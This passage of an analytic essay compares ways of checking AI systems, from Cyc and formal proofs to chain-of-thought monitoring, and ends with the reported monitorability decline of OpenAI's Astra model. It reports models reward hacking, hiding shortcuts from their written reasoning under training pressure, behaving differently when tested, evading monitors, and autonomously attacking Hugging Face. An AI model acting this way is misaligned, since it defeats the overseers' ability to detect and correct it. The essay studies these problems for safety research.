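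The main obstacle was the small irregularities in the weights. Each is harmless by itself, and in the real network they mostly don't add up. But unless a proof includes the reason they don't, it must allow for the case where they do, much as the interval method for the two-neuron network allowed both neurons to output 1 at once. When the team simplified three of the network's tables of numbers separately and combined the worst cases, the possible error was many times larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small, and the problem would get worse with more layers.

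The experiment is also a fair test of whether the opacity comes from the method or the subject matter, because the task is very simple. A programmer can find the largest of four numbers with a loop that keeps the largest number seen so far. That property is a loop invariant, which proves the program correct on every input in a few lines, and the same proof works for a list of a million numbers. The networks got about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs wrong on average, and the researchers had to choose between a very long proof and a weak one. The difficulty came from training a network and trying to prove something about the result, not from the complexity of the subject matter.

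Whether the opacity comes from the method or the subject matter may depend on how the system is checked. Much of the difficulty of reading a language model probably comes from its subject matter, as 1a3orn argued, and any other system that covered as much would also be enormous. Proving things about a network is hard even when the subject is trivial. Conversation adds a third difficulty, the lack of a specification, which depends on the task and would be the same for hand-written rules.

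*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) reports that compact proofs still work only on small networks. It reports the same limit for a related method that finds the part of a network responsible for a behaviour and proves that it matches the whole. The networks that Gross and colleagues studied lacked the layers of ordinary neurons that Cammarata labels, so nobody has yet combined compact proofs with neuron labelling on a language model.

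Two of the largest research groups have moved away from seeking a complete understanding of networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could directly help solve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. The team had long aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how they interact, but now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from what they write, and AI systems have misbehaved in ways that need investigation.

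An investigation of that sort usually depends on what was happening inside a model when it acted, so researchers need reliable labels for the parts that were active at the time. They are getting better at producing these labels, and they don't need a proof about how the model would behave on other inputs.

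## Attempts to build AI that is checkable by design

Interpretability researchers start with a trained network. A few groups instead tried to build AI that people could check from the start. If any of them had produced a capable system that people could read or prove things about, the field would have passed up a real alternative to opaque networks.

### Forty years of Cyc

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, started the Cyc project in 1984 to give computers the common sense that expert systems lacked. A medical program given a description of reddish spots on a rusty car might conclude that the car had measles. Lenat set out to write down the everyday knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because their readers already have it. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table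 isn't a table.

Cyc's staff read ordinary sentences and looked for facts the writer had taken for granted. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a sentence in which someone leads a horse into a barn while "its head" is still wet. Readers know that the wet head is the horse's because barns have no heads. A staff member would record that horses have heads, generalize this to animals, translate it into a logical language called CycL and check it by hand.

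According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of Cyc, the project produced about 30 million statements, cost about $200 million and took about 2,000 person-years. Lenat and Marcus also give 2,000 person-years, and "tens of millions" of statements. Liu's figures average about eight minutes of work per statement, although the team had once estimated 80 minutes per rule. Reading every statement at one a minute would take one person about 250 years of normal working hours.

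Like MYCIN, Cyc can show its reasoning. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, Cyc concludes that a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling, by combining rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". It can list every step and the source of every rule it used. But the rules are only usually true, so Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument rather than a proof. If an argument depends on six rules that each independently hold 95% of the time, all six hold together only about 74% of the time.

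Proving things about Cyc as a whole would be harder. CycL can express statements about beliefs, hopes and other statements, and no program can work out everything that follows from statements in so rich a language. Cyc once used a general theorem prover as a last resort, but the team switched it off about a decade before 2023, after noticing that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row. Cyc now relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem. Even if they find no argument for a dangerous conclusion, that conclusion may still follow from Cyc's rules.

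Lenat also gave up on making the whole collection consistent. Cyc sorts its statements into contexts, so Socrates can be alive in one context and dead in another. By 2010 there were more than 20,000 contexts, some 50 levels deep in the hierarchy, and a trained person could need several minutes to choose the right one for a new statement. To check Cyc, the software that searched small rule bases for conflicts would have needed information about which contexts were supposed to agree.

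Reading Cyc's statements one by one would not have revealed some of its mistakes. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it. It contained the correct statement that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but nobody had added one saying that a statue has to keep its shape.

Lenat expected that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading, at first by about 1995, but this never happened. Cyc could turn CycL into stiff English, but the team never got it to turn ordinary English reliably into CycL. Customers who typed questions usually had to pick from Cyc's suggested interpretations.

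Cyc found paying users. Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic used it to search heart-surgery records, and a bank used it to look for insider trading. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Cyc flagged one possible case after inferring from an old organisational chart that two people had sat next to each other and so probably knew each other. Liu found only two applications described in detail, and judged that the known commercial ones did nothing that ordinary expert systems and database software couldn't do.

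Liu's essay is openly hostile in places, but Cyc's supporters concede much of its argument. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, calls Cyc "awesome in its scope, and unwieldy in its implementation" and says its biggest problem for academics was that it was proprietary. Cyc never took part in public benchmarks, and Ernest Davis and Marcus complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of the system. Cyc's developer released a partial version in 2001 and withdrew it in 2017. So Cyc could justify each answer to its customers, but outsiders could not check how good the answers were.

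Cyc is the best evidence on whether a readable general AI could have been built. A stable team worked on it for forty years, and it did not come close to what language models do. The evidence is limited, since Cyc's $200 million is little beside what companies now spend on neural networks, and the project tested only Lenat's design. But money was probably not the main obstacle, because Cyc got stuck on understanding ordinary language, which networks that learn from text did well.

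### MIRI's search for new foundations

In 2018 MIRI announced that it was looking for a replacement for gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of weights by which neural networks learn. Nate Soares (2018), who then ran the organisation, wrote that an advanced AI built on principles like those of current systems would be too opaque to align. MIRI wanted a method that was as widely applicable as gradient descent but "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go".

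Soares wanted to find parts of thinking that people could understand clearly "without being GOFAI", short for "good old-fashioned AI", a nickname for symbolic AI. MIRI did not expect to compete with machine learning on speed or cost, and Soares warned that its methods would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. MIRI's immediate aim was to become less confused about what optimisation is and how to direct it at a chosen task. To test its ideas, the team wrote experimental programs, many in Haskell, a programming language with strict rules about what kind of data each piece of code may handle.

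In December 2020 MIRI reported "less concrete progress than we expected" and scaled the work back to look for approaches with better odds.

MIRI's unsuccessful effort is much weaker evidence than Cyc about whether such an AI is possible. It lasted only a few years and involved a small group. MIRI had decided not to publish the technical details, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers hit a fundamental obstacle, chose a poor starting point or ran out of patience. Still, people who were convinced that gradient descent was dangerous, and had money to look for a substitute, did not quickly find one.

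### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A later proposal leaves the opaque network in place and tries to prove things about what it does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI. The 17 authors include Seshia, Szegedy, who described adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, who helped to develop Reluplex. Their proposal has three parts:

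- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that anyone can check.

Jeannin's work on aircraft collision avoidance already had a world model, a safety specification and a verifier on a small scale. The world model was its equations of motion, the specification was a forbidden zone around each aircraft, and the verifier was its proof software. Jeannin's formula for a safe advisory applies equally well to advice from a table or a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues say that, for the same reason, a guarantee can hold even if the AI remains uninterpretable.

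Many proofs about networks need no world model because they concern only inputs and outputs. One such property is "never recommend tetracycline for a child under eight." Proving "never give advice that makes a patient worse" would require a world model, because the verifier would need to know what happens to patients who take the advice.

Engineers can write the world model by hand for an aircraft controller, but probably not for an AI that deals with patients or an economy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a program that experts then audit, or that a learning system could infer many possible models from data and weigh them by how well they fit. Their most ambitious option is a model that people have proved to be a faithful simplification of the laws of physics. They rank specifications on a similar scale, from a panel of people giving its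 impressions of whether the system is safe, at the bottom, to a specification that encodes everything humans might want in every situation, which nobody knows how to write.

### What the proof leaves out

The main objection is that nobody can prove that the world model and the specification are right. A proof holds only for the environment it assumes, and whether the real world matches that environment has to be checked by observation. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a new molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

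They have three replies to the worry that the world is too complicated to model. One is to include the uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and at each step the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε. The guarantee then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, a one-in-a-million chance of error per step gives 99.9%, but one in a thousand gives only 37%. Someone still has to estimate ε, because the proof can't supply it.

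Another reply is that an AI can seriously threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires accurate predictions, so accurate world models must be possible. This reply seems weaker because the AI's own model might be as unreadable as the rest of it. An attacker also needs to predict only how one plan will turn out, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover every way things could go wrong.

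The best reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. A company that tests a chatbot for months assumes that its users will behave roughly as the testers did. The group points out that people found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. A critic can at least dispute an explicit assumption, much as a doctor could dispute rule 037.

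People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both readable and very accurate, so they suggest listing a range of things each person might do and requiring the proof to cover all of them. But a broad range can make the proof impossible. If a self-driving car must be safe whatever pedestrians do, including jumping out from behind a parked van, no moving car can be proven safe. Somebody has to decide which behaviour to rule out, and accidents will happen when they rule out something people actually do.

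Some researchers would rather learn the world model from data. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate prediction does not make a world model safe, because errors in what the system observes, remembers or does with its predictions can all lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) outlines a research direction in which agents would learn a predictive model and, alongside it, a simpler symbolic version that verifiers can analyse. Researchers can already measure how far some learned models depart from their simplified versions.

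### What Britain's programme changed

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed the programme, which started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper", a verified system that checks what the AI proposes to do.

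ARIA has since changed most of that plan. It cancelled the strand that would have paid a dedicated team to train AI for this work, and moved the £18 million it had set aside into software for writing and checking proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each new commercial model had been better than he expected, and that he thought many of the abilities he wanted would soon arrive anyway.

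ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to its page, the programme had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and events had proved this wrong. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann has taken over as director from Dalrymple, who is now an adviser.

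The programme now aims mainly to help fleets of AI agents produce formally verified software, starting with cybersecurity. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA was still building and testing the proof software in mid-2026. ARIA highlights an earlier project in which a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. The models are groundwork for a guarantee, and the team is still working with companies on systems that might use them.

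ARIA changed course because ordinary AI improved faster than the programme could move. It had not tried the original plan and failed, so the change doesn't show that guaranteed safe AI can't work. It does matter for the question of choice, because a checkable method that takes ten years to build may never get the chance to compete. ARIA also narrowed its focus from guaranteeing what an AI does in the world to guaranteeing things that an AI makes, such as code.

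### Checked work from an unchecked worker

Gross and colleagues struggled to prove that small networks could find the largest of four numbers, a task that an ordinary loop provably performs. An easier way to get a guaranteed answer from a neural network is to ask a language model to write the loop and a proof that it is correct.

When a model writes a formal proof, nobody has to trust the model, because a small program can check every step, as with the proofs of seL4 and CompCert. In Lean, one of the most widely used proof checkers, this program is called the kernel. It checks the proof in the same way whether the model found it by reasoning, copying or repeated guessing.

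A person still has to check the specification. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the specification should require that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list is bigger. If somebody forgets the first requirement, a program that always returns the biggest number the computer can store will meet the specification, and Lean will accept a proof of that. Ammann makes the same point about ARIA's plans, arguing that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to audit those carefully.

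Language models have been getting better quickly at writing programs and proving that the programs meet a formal specification. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) found that models succeeded on 82% of problems in Dafny, which fills in many proof steps automatically, 44% in Verus, a tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean. The problems differed between languages, so the gaps don't only reflect differences between the languages. On a related Dafny task, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. These figures date from September 2025, so they are probably too low for late-2026 models.

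Writing the specification is a separate skill. In *VERINA*, another 2025 benchmark, Ye, Yan and colleagues found that the best model they tested wrote a correct and complete specification for only 51% of small programming tasks.

A striking example comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open since 2002, together with a version for Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It says that no fast method can reliably tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from those in which hardly any can, unless fast methods exist for all NP-complete problems. To be sure of the result, a mathematician can check that the short Lean statement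 matches the conjecture and leave the long proof to Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs.

A Lean proof doesn't show what the model that wrote it would do with access to a bank account, or even whether the model's next proof will be right. A company could use the model to write a thousand verified programs, and the model could still delete the company's files on the next job, because Lean checked only the programs.

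A proved program can also misbehave in ways its specification doesn't cover. A firewall that lets through the right traffic might still reveal a password through tiny differences in its response time. The risk is larger when the program's author might be hostile and look for such gaps. The approach therefore works best for things that can be specified exactly, such as sorting routines, firewalls and theorems. The kernel can't check a model's advice on a difficult conversation with a colleague, because such advice has no exact specification.

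### Would AI write symbolic AI?

seL4 took people about 20 person-years to prove, and Cyc took 2,000 to write. AI agents might now do such work far more cheaply. Ammann cites a test in which an AI model rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists that would have taken a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. This raises the possibility that AI programmers could write the readable AI that people never managed to write.

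Some researchers expect AI to bring back parts of the symbolic approach. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, come closest to expecting a full revival. Their paper *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) proposes letting a neural network learn a task, using AI to extract what it learned, and rewriting that as ordinary code with a proof. *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), by Tegmark and others, tested an early version of this on small networks. The method turned networks into working Python programs for 32 of 62 simple tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve when asked to write the program directly. Programmers can already write code for such tasks by hand, such as adding binary numbers, so the result shows little about tasks that only networks can do.

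Lenat and Marcus wanted to pair Cyc with a language model. The model would handle ordinary English, which Cyc couldn't, and Cyc would look for a logical argument supporting what the model said. They thought people should be suspicious of any claim with no such argument, and of any conclusion Cyc reached that matched nothing anyone had written. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) also argues for adding commonsense reasoning to AI, but notes that Cyc is proprietary and complex, and that researchers outside the company that makes it never embraced it.

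Both of these plans keep the neural network. If an AI instead wrote a new Cyc, with a billion statements rather than 30 million, people could read any one of them, but reading them all would take more than 8,000 working years. A reader who doubted a rule also couldn't rely on its author to explain it, as Clancey did when he asked the doctors about tetracycline, because the author would be a neural network, which might give a plausible reason it had never used.

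## The later shift to language models and what two cases can show

Ten years ago, many researchers expected general AI to grow out of reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error and produce no reasons for their actions. DeepMind trained such agents to play Atari video games and then Go, where AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. OpenAI trained others to play the video game Dota 2. In the early 2020s the leading laboratories moved their main effort to language models, which at least produce reasons in English.

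People who work on AI safety often call the shift to language models lucky. If they are right, the move to neural networks made AI harder to check and the shift to language models made it easier, so anyone predicting the effect of the next change has two cases to learn from.

### Why people welcomed language models

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in a December 2022 essay that agents trained from scratch in games would have pursued simple scores, such as surviving or winning, and would have had hardly any knowledge of human values. Someone would have had to turn those values into a formula and also teach the agents how human society works. Language models came with much of that knowledge, he wrote, and were surprisingly easy to train to behave better.

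An OpenAI experiment from 2016 illustrates the problem with formulas. Researchers rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, assuming that racing well would earn a high score. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players. A person can tell a language model to finish the race, and the model has learned from human writing what that involves.

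An added benefit of language models was visible reasoning, the text that a model writes before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by about forty people, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, explains why a model needs it. A transformer passes each word through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a late layer's result in an early layer, the model has to write it down as a word and read it back in.

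Suppose a network has 60 layers and a problem needs 600 steps, each using one layer and depending on the step before. One pass through the network can do only 60 steps, so the model needs ten passes and must write at least nine notes before its answer. People can usually read the notes because the model learned to use words by predicting what people wrote. On easier problems the model doesn't need notes, but it often writes them anyway.

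These notes have sometimes been startlingly explicit. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training, and one that explained it was transferring money because a website had told it to. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching actions and answers alone. The reasoning also helped investigators after several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative in July 2026. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, that it was one of the few things that let them piece together what had happened.

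The published summary of Korbak's talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025) states, "We got lucky". Developers adopted written reasoning because it made models better at hard tasks, and it also gave them a chance to monitor the models.

### Reasons for doubt

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that learning from human text does not make a system think like a human. He suggested that the internet probably contains a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the list only had to multiply the primes, but a program that could predict them from the product would have to factor large numbers, which is much harder. Predicting text can therefore require abilities that its writers lacked, and a network may make its predictions in a way that no person would recognise. This is a good reason not to assume that a model's internal workings resemble ours.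 It is a weaker argument against the claim that models can follow requests in English, which millions of users check every day.

Writing a goal in words doesn't put that goal into the network. The words serve as an instruction to the model, or as a standard that people and reward models use to grade its answers during training, and the weights then determine what it does. The model in Anthropic's auditing game had a hidden objective that nobody could identify from the instructions people gave it. A written requirement gives a checker something to compare the model's behaviour with, but the checker still has to make the comparison.

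The written reasoning can also leave things out. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the right answer was always A. The models chose A more often, and their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, adding a hint to each question and looking at the cases where it changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Korbak and colleagues accept these limits and regard written reasoning as an extra layer of safety, which can catch some misbehaviour without fully explaining how a model reached its answer.

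Comparisons between language models and reinforcement-learning agents are partly hypothetical, because the agents people once expected, which would learn from scratch to run an office or advise a patient, were never built. The agents that did exist were in some ways easier to check. The rules of Go define winning exactly, and AlphaGo's developers could list the moves it had searched and how often it had considered each one. Thomas McGrath and colleagues later found that they could predict human chess concepts, such as king safety, from the internal activity of AlphaZero, a program that had learned only by playing itself. This suggests that a network can acquire concepts people recognise without learning from human text, at least in a game that people already understand well.

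### Scoring the two shifts

| Way of checking | From rules to neural networks | From reinforcement-learning agents to language models |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Worse: a specialist can dispute a rule but not a weight | Better: people can read the reasoning a model writes, though not its weights |
| Testing | Much the same, except that coverage figures stopped being useful | Mixed: anyone can set a test in plain English, but marking the answers takes judgement |
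| Formal proof | Worse in principle, though hardly anyone had proved anything about an expert system | Worse: proof tools can handle small controllers but no whole language model |
| Having a specification | Much the same for any given task | Better for stating what people want, worse for stating it exactly |

These scores are judgements, and the testing row is the most debatable. A developer could run a Go program through a million games and trust every result, but somebody has to decide whether a language model's advice about a family quarrel was any good. Korbak and colleagues add that language models sometimes detect that people are testing them and may behave differently as a result, which neither MYCIN nor the program steering the boat could have done.

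Formal proof became harder as networks grew and took on more open-ended tasks. Bak and Tran could analyse the collision-avoidance networks together with the aircraft's movements because each network had only about 13,000 parameters and a few inputs. OpenAI's Dota agent, with about 159 million parameters, was already far too large for that kind of analysis. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and took open-ended text as input. Language models have partly compensated for this by writing programs that a proof checker can verify, but those proofs don't verify the model itself.

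The specification row combines two different changes. A sentence such as "don't give medical advice that could hurt someone" states a wish that no one could have expressed to the boat-racing agent, and any user can read it and object to it. But no verifier can take it as the property to be proved. It is therefore easier than before for an auditor to compare behaviour with a written policy, but harder for an engineer to prove that the system meets its specification.

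The second shift was also an improvement only over the systems it replaced, and it did not undo the earlier loss of verifiability. A person can read what a language model writes about its reasoning, but nobody can read the model's knowledge the way a doctor could read MYCIN's rule base.

### Two cases and a wide range

The two shifts could be treated as evidence about how often a change of method makes AI harder to check. Suppose this happens with some fixed probability p, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at first. A shift that made AI harder to check is more likely if p is high, so observing one multiplies the weight on each value by p, while observing a shift that made AI easier to check multiplies it by 1 − p.

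After one case of each kind, the weights follow 6p(1 − p), where the 6 makes them add up to one. The chance that the next shift is worse is the average of p under these weights, which is 0.5. The share of the weight below any value x is 3x² − 2x³, which reaches 2.5% at about x = 0.09. By symmetry, 95% of the weight lies between about 0.09 and 0.91. With no cases, the range would have been 0.025 to 0.975, so the two cases narrow it only slightly.

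If the standard is formal proof, both shifts reduced verifiability. The weights then follow 3p², with an average of 0.75 and a central 95% range of about 0.29 to 0.99 (the cube roots of 0.025 and 0.975). The same history therefore gives even odds or three to one, depending on the method of checking.

The result also depends on what counts as a shift. One could count the spread of statistical methods in the 1990s as a separate shift, since it made systems harder to read but also made it normal to test them on cases outside their training data. One could also count reasoning models, which developers have trained since 2024 to write long chains of thought before they answer. These models write far more for a monitor to read, but their training rewards correct answers and gives little weight to whether the chains of thought are clear.

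| What someone counts | Worse | Better | Average chance that the next shift is worse | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 |
| The two shifts, by readability | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 to 0.91 |
| The two shifts, by formal proof | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.29 to 0.99 |
| Statistical methods as an extra loss | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.19 to 0.93 |
| The same, with reasoning models as a gain | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.15 to 0.85 |
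| The same, with reasoning models as a loss | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.28 to 0.95 |

Every range includes 0.5, so none of these ways of counting rules out an even chance. Even if there had been twenty shifts, half of them for the worse, the range would be about 0.3 to 0.7, and AI has had far fewer. The starting assumption matters about as much as the history. Someone whose earlier beliefs were equivalent to having seen seven losses and one gain would start at 0.8. One more of each would move them to 0.75, while two more losses would move them to 0.83.

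The calculation also wrongly treats the two shifts as independent samples. Language models are neural networks, so the second shift inherited the unreadable weights of the first. The same kinds of people made both choices for similar reasons, mainly performance and cost. If those reasons favor the same outcome each time, the two cases provide less evidence than two independent ones would. On the other hand, hardly anyone in the 1990s considered checkability when abandoning rules. Some of the people who design today's models signed the paper by Korbak and colleagues, and they may choose differently.

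Scoring each shift only as "worse" or "better" also ignores the size of the change. A design that shortened a model's written reasoning by a tenth would count the same as one that removed it.

### Does each generation get harder to read?

Some people see a trend in this history instead of a series of chance outcomes. They argue that the field adopts whatever works best, and that since the 1990s this has been ever larger collections of learned numbers, each harder to read than the last. A plausible reason is that a large table of weights handles images and sounds better than a list of rules does. Images and sounds reach a computer as numbers, a program has to weigh many faint pieces of evidence at once, and the answer is usually a matter of probability.

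Neural networks can become more capable and easier to check at the same time, so they do not have to become more opaque with every generation. Written reasoning is the clearest example. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and one model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The added words moved more of the model's computation into text that anyone could read. In the image network InceptionV1, ordinary design improvements also made the last layer easier to read.

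But these examples are consistent with the trend argument's premise that the field picks methods for capability. Written reasoning spread because it worked. Text was the only place a transformer could keep notes, and the notes happened to be in English. If someone finds a better place to keep them, the same pursuit of capability will push the field away from readable reasoning. So it seems more useful to ask whether the readable way of doing something is still the most efficient way than to count past shifts.

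Even the optimistic reading of neural networks gives some reason to worry about later methods. If 1a3orn is right that no known route to general intelligence is more readable than matrices, a later method is more likely to be less readable than more readable, because there is little room for improvement. AI systems that help design their successors might also settle on a method that no person would have thought of. There is little evidence for either point, but both concern the method itself and don't rely on the two past cases.

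### When training changes the text

Korbak and colleagues describe several ways a model's readable reasoning can deteriorate without any change in the model's design. When most training came from text that people had written or judged, it steadily pushed models to write as people do. Training that rewards only correct answers lacks that pressure, and in earlier experiments language models trained this way drifted away from legible English. Developers may also reward the reasoning itself for being short or inoffensive, and the model then learns to write reasoning that scores well, whatever it is actually doing. Indirect pressure can have some of the same effect, for instance if training polishes a model's answers and the same weights also write its reasoning.

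Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) measures the effect of direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts (getting a high score without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) drew attention to the figures. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

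A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. If the 26% roughly reflects how often the model took shortcuts, shortcuts it didn't mention in its reasoning had become about four times as common. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. But this was one small run, and the shortcuts were in training exercises.

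OpenAI also accidentally graded its models' reasoning, and published an investigation with evidence that this had not damaged monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Perhaps the amount or type of training pressure explains the difference between the two cases. Korbak and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody understood how much of this pressure a chain of thought could undergo before it became less useful for monitoring, and two accidents are not enough to settle the question.

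### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

A different design could remove the need for notes. In latent reasoning, a model carries its intermediate results forward as lists of internal numbers instead of words. One version, the looped transformer, runs the same layers several times before it writes the next word. In the earlier example, running the 60 layers twice could do 120 steps in a pass, so a 600-step problem would need four notes instead of nine, and none if the layers ran ten times.

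Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, has proposed a way to measure this. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a definition by researchers at Google DeepMind and counts the longest chain of computation that does not pass through readable text. For an ordinary transformer, it is roughly

layers × (4 × log₂ of the layer's width + log₂ of the text length + 17),

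with the logarithms rounded up. Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and room for 131,072 word pieces. The logarithms are 12 and 17, so each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 and the depth is 4,920. However long the model writes, the figure stays at 4,920, because every word it writes interrupts the chain. Running the layers twice gives 9,840. A model that took 1,000 steps of latent reasoning between words would reach 4.9 million.

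By this measure, openly available models have hardly changed in recent years. Redwood Research found none that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any private model had more than twice that. Developers got more sequential computation by letting models write more, which kept that computation visible. A weakness of the measure is that it counts written text as readable even if training has turned it into gibberish, so Google's penalised model would have scored the same before and after its training. Its advantage is that a company can calculate it from a design before training starts, whereas the company can measure how well monitoring works only once a model exists.

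### Astra

At the start of September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model used a technique that improved its performance but made less of its thinking visible. According to Kahn, part of the model is a looped transformer, which is attractive because it needs less computing power. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

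Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who signed the paper by Korbak and colleagues, replied that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* treats this as mostly reassuring, and guesses that Astra runs its looped layers three or four times. A model with 32 layers run twice should be no harder to monitor than one with 64 layers run once. Raschka, who writes explanations of how language models work, similarly notes that extra passes add computation between words, as does making a model bigger.

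Astra did prove harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's safety documentation, which describes "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI accepts that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of that evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to try to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. A model can thus behave better on average while its misbehavior becomes harder to notice.

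Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the decline comes from the loops. Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with the loops being a significant cause. Pachocki had already written that monitoring was "unfortunately trending in a negative direction" for reasons that did not depend on the design. According to *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, OpenAI links the decline to rising capability, since Astra can do much more without written reasoning and has more control over what it writes. If that is right, the outlook is probably worse than if the loops were to blame, because a company could give up loops more easily than it could stop making better models.

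*Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) reports that, for years, models' capabilities without written reasoning grew about half as fast as their capabilities with it, so the advantage of written reasoning kept widening. Astra broke that pattern with a large jump in what it can do without written reasoning.

A factor of two in depth may matter. The essay on Astra mentions experiments on open models in which multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubled the length of task a model could do without notes. If that pattern held at greater depths, twice the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. According to the essay, the 1.3 figure is very uncertain, and repeated layers would probably help less than new ones.

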